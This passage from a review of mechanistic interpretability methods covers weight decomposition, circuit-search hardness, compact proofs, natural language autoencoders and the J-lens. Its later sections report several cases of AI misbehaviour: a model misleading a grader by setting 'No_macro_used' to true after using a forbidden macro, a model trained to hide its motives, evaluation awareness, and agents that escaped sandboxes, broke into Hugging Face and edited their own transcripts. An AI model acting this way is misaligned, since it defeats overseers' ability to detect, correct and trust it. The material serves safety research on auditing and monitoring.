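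VPD also penalises subcomponents that are important on many tokens. Two unrelated mechanisms that write along the same direction can merge into one subcomponent, and the earlier losses don't penalise this. The penalty multiplies each use by $\log_2(1+n)$, where *n* is the total number of uses. A merged subcomponent with eight uses has a penalty of 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25, while two separate ones with four uses each have a combined penalty of 8 × log₂ 5, or about 19.

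The decomposition had about 10,000 working subcomponents, of which 205 were important on an average token. The original model's loss was 2.71, compared with 2.72 with all the subcomponents on and 2.94 with only the important ones on. The last figure is 8.5% above the original, a rise about three times the 2.9% limit in the recent studies of neurons. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, which is close to the figure for GPT-4's dictionary, but that dictionary covered only one layer of a far larger model.

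The parts have some advantages over a dictionary's latents. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed up to eight times as many subcomponents, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly stricter count), whereas transcoders used nearly all the latents they were given. Feature splitting therefore seems to be much less of a problem for VPD. VPD also gave a better balance of sparsity and accuracy than transcoders with their usual training, but this advantage disappeared when both were trained on the same objectives.

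The method can also split up attention, which most circuit tracing treats as fixed. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent make several heads in the same layer attend to recent tokens. Removing the interaction between these two subcomponents largely removes that attention in all of those heads. Analyzing each head separately would have divided this single mechanism among them.

### Six parts or 150?

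Bushnaq and colleagues also used their model to test the objection to pruned circuits. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. Ordinary pruning found six subcomponents that raise this to 90%. Some carry the fact that the subject is female forward from "princess" to the next token, and the others respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her", but many others in the real model affect whether it favors a different word. When the researchers searched for strengths of the omitted subcomponents that would damage the prediction, the probability of "her" fell below 0.05%. When they built this search into the pruning, 150 subcomponents remained, and the same search then left the probability at 44%.

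How much robustness to demand is an open question. The whole decomposition withstands a 20-step search for damaging strengths fairly well, with a KL divergence of 0.83, but it fails completely after 320 steps, when the divergence reaches 40. Some of that failure may be harmless, because a long search can add up tiny accidental effects that would never coincide in normal use. The researchers suggest requiring enough robustness for the ablations and edits that people want to make.

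Editing is a more practical test. In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a Goodfire researcher destroyed the same model's ability to predict German by changing one number, the strength of a subcomponent whose label mentioned only German. This took about four German tokens of training data, while a standard fine-tuning method needed 32 for a similar result. Predictions in French and Spanish hardly got worse, but those in Italian did, and the subcomponent turned out not to be purely German. The comparison also understates how much data the edit needed, because the decomposition had already processed a lot of German text.

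### What would either route need at frontier size?

Compute is the obvious obstacle to sparse training. If a dense model costs $100 million to train, a sparse one of equal ability would cost $10 billion to $100 billion at the current ratio. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce or fully explain a frontier model. They hope to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and look for circuits that recur in larger models. That plan depends on sparse and dense models sharing mechanisms, and the bridges give only early evidence that they do.

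Parameter decomposition doesn't make the model less capable, but it still has to scale up a great deal. Llama 3's largest version has about 14,000 times as many weights as the part of the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. Training the decomposition means running the whole model repeatedly to find damaging strengths, so each step takes more compute as the model grows. In their post on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers still describe the approach as "more-or-less ready" for models people care about.

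VPD's results were less encouraging in an outside test. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied it to one matrix of Gemma 2 2B. A judge model was given four passages that activated a component and one that didn't, and had to pick the odd one out. It was right 20% of the time, no better than guessing. The paper's own method, which ties each component to a feature in the activations, scored 62%. The paper also applied this method to one matrix of Qwen3-8B. VPD might do better with more tuning or on a whole model.

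Cao and colleagues made their method easier to scale by training each component to help reproduce the output of its own matrix, without running the later layers. They also dropped two requirements that had mixed or negative effects in their tests: that the components add up to the original weights, and that they remain separate under ablation. The resulting components are easier to label, but without those requirements there is less reason to think that explanations of single inputs will combine into an explanation of the whole model.

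Even a successful decomposition would leave much to explain. VPD identifies which subcomponents matter for a given token, and gradients estimate how strongly one subcomponent affects another, but neither describes how subcomponents combine in the MLP's non-linear function. Bushnaq and colleagues have only preliminary evidence that these combinations are simple.

Both groups suggest saving compute by studying a narrow set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 using just two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play, and found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing one or two of them selectively made the correct sport less likely. The risk with so little data is that most of the model's weights are unused, and training can build a new, smaller circuit out of them instead of finding the original. To discourage this,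 they replaced only a random selection of layers at a time, so that the decomposed parts had to work with the model's original weights.

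## Are there limits in principle?

Training larger dictionaries and running more ablations take compute and labour, both of which may get cheaper. But some problems might remain even for a researcher with unlimited access to a network's weights and activations. The search for the right circuit could take too long, and there might be no single right circuit.

### How hard is it to find a small circuit?

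There are about 10³¹ ways to choose six of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3 8B. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 400 trillion years. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether a better algorithm could avoid testing every set.

They studied MLPs, treating each neuron as a unit. A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that produces the full network's output without the other neurons. The circuit must do this on known inputs in a local query and on every possible input in a global query.

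| What the researcher wants | Local query | Global query |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit below a given size | NP-complete | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | At least NP-hard |
| A small set whose activations, copied from another input, produce that input's output | NP-complete | At least NP-hard |
| A small set that overlaps every sufficient circuit | At least NP-hard | At least NP-hard |
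| A sufficient circuit with one neuron known to be indispensable to it | Fast | Unknown |

A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly. But unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can always find an answer in polynomial time. Global sufficiency is harder because even checking a circuit means confirming that it agrees with the full network on every possible input. An MLP with 100 yes-or-no input variables has about 10³⁰ possible inputs.

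Finding circuits remains hard even when the search is limited to small ones. The number of steps in an exhaustive search grows with the sixth power of the network's size for a six-neuron circuit, and with the tenth power for a ten-neuron circuit. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm that works on every network can keep the exponent from growing with the size of the circuit. Nor can any fast algorithm guarantee finding a circuit with at most a fixed number of neurons more than the smallest.

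The last row of the table describes what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. One way to find one is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons present just before the change form a sufficient circuit, and the last one removed is indispensable to it. The circuit may still contain thousands of neurons that it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular search methods, which also remove components one by one, succeed mainly at this easier task.

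These hardness results all concern the worst case. The proofs rely on networks whose weights encode a hard problem, and training on text may never produce such a network. Logic solvers often handle NP-complete problems well in practice, and researchers could translate the local queries into a form these solvers accept. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes the problems easier, but they think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary.

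A circuit can be useful without being the smallest. Shilov and colleagues found their six neurons for "an" without searching 10³¹ sets, and subsets of five did almost as well on average. Finding good circuits may still be possible despite the hardness results, which rule out a general guarantee of finding the smallest one. The gap between local and global queries is more worrying, since a circuit that passes every test on one dataset may fail elsewhere, as some of the pruned pronoun circuits did.

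### Several explanations for one network

Faster search wouldn't help if several incompatible explanations fit equally well. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough that every candidate explanation could be checked. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from an algorithm instead, several algorithms matched the same network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it.

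Redundant neurons are one reason that more than one circuit can explain the same behavior, since a circuit with only one of them can pass the usual test of sufficiency. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), neurons A and B each copy a yes-or-no input X, and either can turn the output on by itself. The circuit through A and the circuit through B are the same size, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. No other general preference for simplicity can either, because the neurons are interchangeable.

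Interventions can show which circuit is correct. If X is off and the researcher forces A on, the real network's output turns on, but the output of the circuit containing only B stays off. Forcing B on rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both neurons matches the network in every test. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

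Interventions may not settle what the neurons compute, either. Suppose a network detects whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Neuron P is 1 if at least one input is on, neuron Q is 1 if both are, and the output is P − Q. The last step could be described as "P and not Q" or "P differs from Q". Both descriptions are right for all four possible inputs, because Q is never on without P. Forcing Q on and P off gives an output of −1, which matches neither description.

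### Can any algorithm be matched to any network?

Researchers who start from an algorithm often use a framework called causal abstraction. Suppose a prompt introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to". An algorithm could record whether the giver was the first or second person named and then output the other name. To test whether a model does this, researchers run it on two prompts, take the part of the hidden vector thought to hold this record in one run, and copy it into the other. The model passes if its answer changes as the algorithm's would. The share of these tests it passes is called its interchange-intervention accuracy.

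The record may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first train an invertible map φ that rewrites the hidden vector *h* in new coordinates. They replace some of those coordinates and convert the result back:

$$h'=\varphi^{-1}\big(\text{chosen coordinates of }\varphi(h_{\text{source}}),\ \text{the rest of }\varphi(h_{\text{base}})\big).$$

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if φ can be any invertible function, almost any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different hidden vectors, and that some vector in each layer leads to each possible output. A complicated enough φ can then turn every mixture of coordinates into a vector that produces the answer the algorithm requires. Because φ itself performs the algorithm's computation,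 the match reveals nothing about the network.

This also happened in experiments. On the task with the two names, a non-linear map scored 100% for Pythia models with random weights, although those models couldn't do the task at all. In the 410-million-weight model, an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly at every stage of training. A linear map did so only once the model was fully trained, and its score roughly followed the model's own ability.

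The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, but this assumes that the model stores the relevant variable linearly. Models don't always do so. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, uses a curve to count characters. Linear maps can also produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a model with an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but affects nothing. Another direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

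Suppose the gender neuron is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", while the verb direction is −1 for both, which means singular. A linear map can define a new coordinate halfway between the two directions. Copying this coordinate from a sentence about a woman to one about a man adds 3 to both values, so the verb direction moves from −1 to 2 and the model writes "are" instead of "is". Gender now seems to control the verb, although the model never uses it that way. The paper reports finding such features in real models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

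Another response is to accept several explanations, as long as each predicts the model's behaviour or helps people control it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that even a match through an unrestricted map guarantees perfect control with respect to the algorithm's own what-if questions. That may be enough for steering a model on familiar inputs, but not for predicting how it will behave on new ones. In the 2025 study, the non-linear maps had low accuracy on names that hadn't appeared in training. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore a useful safeguard, although it can't prove that an explanation is the only one.

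### Would a random network give the same result?

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which tested many small brain regions without correcting for the number of tests, found some that seemed to respond. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests of pure noise produce about 50 false positives.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability needs similar safeguards. It treats an explanation as an estimate, like an average calculated from a sample. Researchers should state which questions *q* the explanation must answer, which explanations they considered, and how they measure mistakes. The quality of an explanation *e* is then its expected error:

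$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to }q,\ e\text{'s answer to }q)\big].$$

Here *D* measures the difference between two answers. If the best explanation still has a large error, the researchers were considering the wrong kind of explanation. If several explanations have the same small error, the researchers should report all of them. They should also show how much the result changes with different data or random seeds.

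The paper also recommends running the same method on networks that lack the mechanism, such as copies with random weights. If *B* copies give scores $T_1,\dots,T_B$ and the real network scores $T$, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}.$$

If nine of 100 random copies do at least as well as the real network, *p* is 10/101, or about 0.1. Even 20 copies can give a p-value below 0.05.

The choice of comparison can reverse a conclusion. Linear probes on BERT, a language model from 2018, predicted whether a film review was positive much better than chance. But no layer was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies. A third test predicted the coordinates of places from a small Pythia model's activations. The token embeddings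 alone explained about 45% of the variance, so most of the location information the probe found was present before the first layer had computed anything.

A probe that fails the test gives no evidence that training created the information it finds. The information may still be in the network, since random layers can pass on what the embeddings contain. Heap and colleagues raised the same problem for labels, using autoencoders trained on random networks. Circuits can be tested too, and *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* checked how well six published circuits preserved the behaviour, how localised the behaviour was and whether the circuits were minimal. Circuits that people had built into a model met these criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

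*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that beating a random network is a low bar. In the example with neurons A and B, both incomplete circuits would easily beat a random one. Statistics can show that the evidence doesn't distinguish between the two circuits, but researchers need a new intervention to tell them apart.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

A stricter approach is to use an explanation to prove something about the network's behaviour. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP. The models read four numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. They were right 99.92% of the time on average.

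The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and takes roughly 140 trillion operations. To shorten it, the researchers used what they had learned about the attention head, which attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. If the input contains 40 once and 39 three times, the 40 gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53% of the attention.

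Because a head's output is a weighted average, the proof can skip most inputs. For example, in the input 12, 30, 50, 20, the largest number is 50 and the last is 20. If the model is right whenever the other two numbers are replaced by copies of numbers already in the input, leaving at most three distinct values, it must also be right on the original input. Checking only these simpler inputs took about 34 million operations and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. Shorter proofs took about two million operations but guaranteed only 70.2%.

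The guarantees fall because a proof has to assume the worst possible values for anything the explanation leaves out, whereas an ordinary ablation might replace those parts with their averages. The proof can combine values that could never occur together, for instance by treating the largest number as 5 in one part of the calculation and 60 in another. The 70.2% proof limited this mismatch by using knowledge of which parts vary little. Without that step, the guarantee dropped to 34.9%.

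Unexplained noise makes this much worse. If 100 small errors of 0.01 have random signs, they typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that doesn't account for their signs must allow for a total of 1. If the correct answer leads by 0.5, the errors won't change the model's answer in practice, but the proof fails. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers. Interference from superposition could be noise of this kind.

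Proof length and the strength of the guarantee are still a good test of an explanation, because vague labels don't shorten a proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) discusses compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) seeks provable guarantees for automated circuit discovery. For large models, Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens, which would be less certain.

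### Can anyone show that a property is absent?

One working trigger is enough to show that a model has a backdoor, but showing that it has none means proving something about every input, as with the global queries that Adolfi and colleagues found especially hard. Finding a benign circuit for the model's behaviour doesn't rule out a backdoor, because another circuit may produce the same behaviour on the tested inputs and act differently when the trigger appears.

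A search for a particular representation has a similar weakness. If a linear probe finds no sign of deception, the model may still represent it non-linearly, or only in situations the test left out. A more flexible probe doesn't help much, since it might find "deception" even in a random network.

Even a proof may not cover the cases that matter. The 95.3% guarantee allows errors on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and a backdoor might need only one. A proof about the worst input would rule out such a backdoor, but unexplained noise makes that proof hard to obtain.

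Researchers can still measure how often a method finds deliberately planted properties. Suppose one model in ten has a backdoor, and an audit detects 90% of these backdoors with no false alarms. A clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor from 10% to about 1.1%. If the audit catches only half of the backdoors that occur in practice, because they differ from the planted ones, the probability after a clean result is about 5.3%.

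## How far do the methods reach in frontier models?

Researchers also use planted faults to test the tools that now work on the largest models. These tools mostly translate the activations at one place in a model into words, rather than tracing a computation or dividing the model into parts. This loses much of what a circuit would provide, but it works on models as large as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic examined this way before releasing it.

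### From an activation to text and back

Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation vector and then rebuilds it, but the compressed version is a few short paragraphs of English instead of a list of latents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they are studying.

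The first copy, the verbaliser *V*, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the vector itself inserted in place of one token's embedding. It writes an explanation *z* of up to about 500 tokens. The second copy, the reconstructor *R*, contains only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the explanation, without seeing the original text, and outputs its best guess at the activation *h*. Training minimises the error of that guess:

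$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2,\qquad z\sim V(h).$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because it samples its text one token at a time and no gradient passes through the sampling. Its reward increases as the reconstruction error decreases.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. Two copies of a language model could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both copies on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked it to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text, and they acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. Rewording the finished explanations, shuffling their paragraphs or translating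 them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

NLAs are scored by the fraction of variance explained. For example, if activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and the average squared error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The summaries alone scored 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their explanations still miss between a fifth and two fifths of the variance.

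### What the explanations revealed about Claude

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or another language. The NLA's explanations mentioned the language long before the model used it, and in one case at a point in the prompt before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue. This suggested that the model was fixated on the user's supposed native language. The researchers then searched the training data for a cause and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

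In another test, the model used a tool rigged to return 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the explanations, it had worked out 491 before it called the tool. The explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. An attribution graph supported the claim that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. Latents for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the question, and the model attended more strongly to its own early answer than to the tool's.

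The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, produced a more worrying example. A training task prohibited macros, but the model used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The explanations described this as a trick to mislead a grader, though the model's written output never mentioned a grader.

Researchers can also use an NLA to test its own explanations by intervention. For a poem in which Opus 4.6 was going to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they edited the explanation to be about a mouse. They ran the reconstructor on both versions and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. When it worked, the model usually used "mouse" or "house" as the rhyme. A second experiment is more informative because the edit didn't contain the answer. A system prompt rewarded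 even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs more systematically on five tasks where they knew some of the information the activation should contain. Scores rose during training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, the Opus score rose from 83% to 86%. These results show that training improves NLAs, but they don't show that such questions require an NLA, because a language model that simply read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks.

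### Themes are more reliable than details

The explanations often contain false statements about the text, and training hardly changed how often. For example, an explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Statements about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting a true statement usually harms the reconstructor's output more than deleting a false one, but this difference is too noisy to determine whether an individual statement is true.

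Auditors care most about the verbaliser's statements on what the model suspects or intends, but they can't check these against the text as they can statements about the text itself. The verbaliser is also a complete language model that can draw its own conclusions. If an activation represented only "chemistry question in exam format", the verbaliser might infer that this was a benchmark and write that the model knew it was being tested.

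Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this problem for evaluation awareness, where a model represents that it is being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and counted the response as aware if the explanation for any of those tokens referred to a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. The share of aware responses rose when the researchers steered the model toward evaluation awareness, fell when they steered it away, and tended to fall when they rewrote the prompts to look more realistic.

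These changes are good evidence that the measure tracks something in the model, but its absolute level means much less. If one explanation in 1,000 referred to a test by mistake, the rule would wrongly count about 5% of responses as aware, and if one in 100 did, it would wrongly count about 39%. The researchers estimated the noise level from 50 ordinary coding sessions, of which the rule flagged two. Both were conversations about designing evaluations. With only 50 sessions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The measure can also be too low. In a scenario designed to tempt the model into blackmail, it detected awareness less often than the model openly wrote about it, apparently because 50 random tokens often missed the relevant passage.

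### An audit with a known answer

A deliberately misaligned version of Haiku 3.5 provides a firmer test, because its makers knew what was wrong with it. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which claimed that the reward models used in training share 52 biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal the reason. An AI agent had to discover both the odd habits and their common cause.

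Agents with an NLA could find the cause without seeing the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They had latents for particular habits, including chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

The NLA's own training didn't include the invented study, but the NLA started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned. An auditor could legitimately do the same with a real model. The choice of layer is a bigger concern, because nobody would know which layer to choose in a new audit. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had already located the relevant representation. The output of NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned individual habits but not their cause. The NLA also didn't help agents that could search only the pretraining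 documents, because a search for "reward model" found the invented study almost immediately.

Using NLAs takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript then requires generating about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider that transcript length about the practical limit, although production audits often involve much longer ones.

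### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer a researcher's questions about an activation, such as which language the input text is in. The Transformer Circuits Thread announced this work by Karvonen and colleagues on 19 December 2025. Unlike an NLA, an oracle needs training examples with known answers. For example, researchers might tell a model to discuss quantum mechanics, save an activation from the conversation, and train the oracle to name the subject. The oracle then has to generalise to questions whose answers nobody knows.

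Questions are useful to an auditor who already has a suspicion, but they can also bias the answer. An oracle asked whether a model represents the user as Russian might answer yes because the question makes it plausible. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple changes in wording shifted the scores by up to 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The narrow set of training questions probably made both problems worse. Still, an unprompted mention of Russian in an NLA's explanation is stronger evidence than a "yes" from an oracle.

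### Words the model is ready to use

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, doesn't need a second language model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, designed it to show which words an activation makes a model more likely to produce, either now or later in the text. They slightly change the residual stream at layer ℓ and position *t* and calculate the effect on the final layer at the same position and every later one. They average these effects over positions and 1,000 prompts:

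$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]\quad (t'\ge t),\qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ replaces all the layers after ℓ, and the model's unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the result into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout. An older method, the logit lens, multiplies an intermediate activation directly by $W_U$, which gives meaningless words in earlier layers if the model represents things differently there.

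Averaging over prompts is meant to distinguish directions that generally make the model more likely to mention a concept from those that do so only on one prompt. Suppose pushing along one direction raises the score of "France" by 0.4 on each of 1,000 prompts, while pushing along another raises it by 20 on one prompt and has no effect on the rest. The averages are 0.4 and 0.02, so the lens associates mainly the first direction with "France". But averaging can also hide real effects. If a direction raised a score by 1 in half of all contexts and lowered it by 1 in the other half, the average would be zero even though the direction affected the score in every context.

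The J-lens takes far less compute to use than an NLA. In a model the size of Llama 3 8B, reading one layer would take about 540 million multiplications per token, roughly 7% of what the model needs to process the token. But the readout is a ranked list of single tokens, so it represents phrases poorly, and in roughly the first third of the model it is mostly noise. Some positions in the text also have very noisy gradients, which distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort the activations into clusters, calculate a separate matrix for each, and learn how to combine them, which mostly means discarding the bad clusters. Their J++ lens finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens does, though they ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

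### A small shared workspace

Gurnee and colleagues use the lens to argue that language models have something like a global workspace. Global workspace theory, which comes from neuroscience, holds that the brain consists of many specialised processes that run unconsciously, and that a small amount of information becomes conscious when a shared workspace makes it available to all of them. The researchers claim that the representations a model can put into words are also the ones it uses for flexible reasoning, but they take no position on whether models have experiences.

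The relevant part of the activations, called the J-space, contains every positively weighted sum of a few J-lens directions. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 silently computed 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, 9 and then 7 appeared in the J-space.

Interventions give more direct evidence. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the J-space directions for "Spanish" and "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. When questioned, the model said the passage was in French, gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, and named the franc as the country's currency before the euro. But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. Similarly, removing the strongest J-space representations left most basic abilities intact but impaired performance on tasks that needed flexible reasoning. So a model seems to hold a fact like "this is Spanish" in at least two forms, and the lens detects only one of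 them.

The researchers also used training to test a prediction of the theory. If silent reasoning uses representations of what a model might say, then changing what it would say should change how it acts. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and removing the new representations from the J-space largely undid the improvement.

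In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic invited, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues report that the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in any layer. It holds about 25 active concepts at a time, but many are different words for parts of one idea. Later analyses put the number of coherent ideas at one or two per layer and about six in total. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, call the finding a landmark but list differences from the brain. Human working memory holds perhaps three or four items, and it is unclear whether the model's capacity limits resemble human ones. The brain keeps items active through loops that a transformer lacks within a single pass. Dehaene and Naccache also wanted evidence that information enters the workspace abruptly, as it does in people, and further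 tests with ambiguous input supported this.

Their commentary also bears on modularity, because the J-space has no neurons of its own. It is a set of directions in the same units that carry everything else, so a function can be distinct even when no separate group of neurons performs it. The J-space also accounts for a low share of the variance, so examining it may miss some of what the model does. For example, Claude's count of the characters in a line stays outside the J-space unless Claude is asked about it. A harmful habit that had become equally routine might not appear there either.

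Neel Nanda's commentary includes an independent replication of some of the J-lens findings on an open model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on another and concludes that the work neither shows nor rules out subjective experience. Ayonrinde and Lindsey published their code and an interactive demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B, and Shone and Dunlap used J-lens readouts to choose neurons in open models. The basic readout therefore works on models other than Claude, but the larger claims about a workspace rest mainly on experiments that only Anthropic can run.

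### From audits to monitors

Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-lens for safety tests. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the J-space when Claude was in an artificial scenario, and removing them could lead to harmful behaviour that the model hadn't otherwise shown. If that happens, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour outside it. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

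Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic wants to use such tools on deployed models. Developers have relied heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

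Such monitors can be much simpler than NLAs. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a high score). Goodfire trained probes to detect this signal in real time. Probes need labelled examples, so NLAs and the J-lens are more useful for finding problems that nobody has thought to label.

A security incident in July 2026 shows how unevenly such methods were still used. AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning, according to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026). METR found that agents had made small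 changes to about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it couldn't rule out having missed better forgeries.

Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's own report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and found none of them in either. Someone may still have examined the activations, but METR wrote that it couldn't query the main model and that OpenAI had said its own researchers couldn't either. The incident isn't evidence that activation monitors fail, because there is no sign that anyone used one. OpenAI wasn't running its monitor of written reasoning, which the company says would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

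### Is full understanding still the goal?

Most of these tools show what a model represents at some point, but not how the model computed it. Some research teams now accept that limit in order to get useful results. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. It wants to work on problems where interpretability researchers have an advantage and to measure progress by experiment. One reason, which Henry quotes, is that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as how large models act as agents in complex environments with long chains of reasoning. A method that takes hours to explain one token of a short prompt is of little use for studying such behaviours.

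A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had aimed to decompose models into parts and describe how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to research that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey cites the decline of written reasoning as a source of evidence, as well as real incidents in which AI systems attacked people's computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigating these incidents often requires knowing what the model represented when it acted.

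In a 2025 essay, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott called the search for mechanisms misguided. They argued that large models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that nobody should expect to compress one into an explanation a person could follow. They preferred to study a model's high-level representations and behaviour. The J-lens and NLAs partly support their view, because both methods work on models whose circuits nobody has mapped.

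Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, still defends the ambitious goal. He argues that people fix problems more reliably when they understand the cause, and that researchers can measure progress by how small and faithful their circuits are. The best support comes from small models. The circuit for nested brackets let researchers predict mistakes that nobody had noticed, which a list of words from a lens would not have let them do. Cammarata is also optimistic, arguing that most neurons are already understandable, even in models with trillions of weights.

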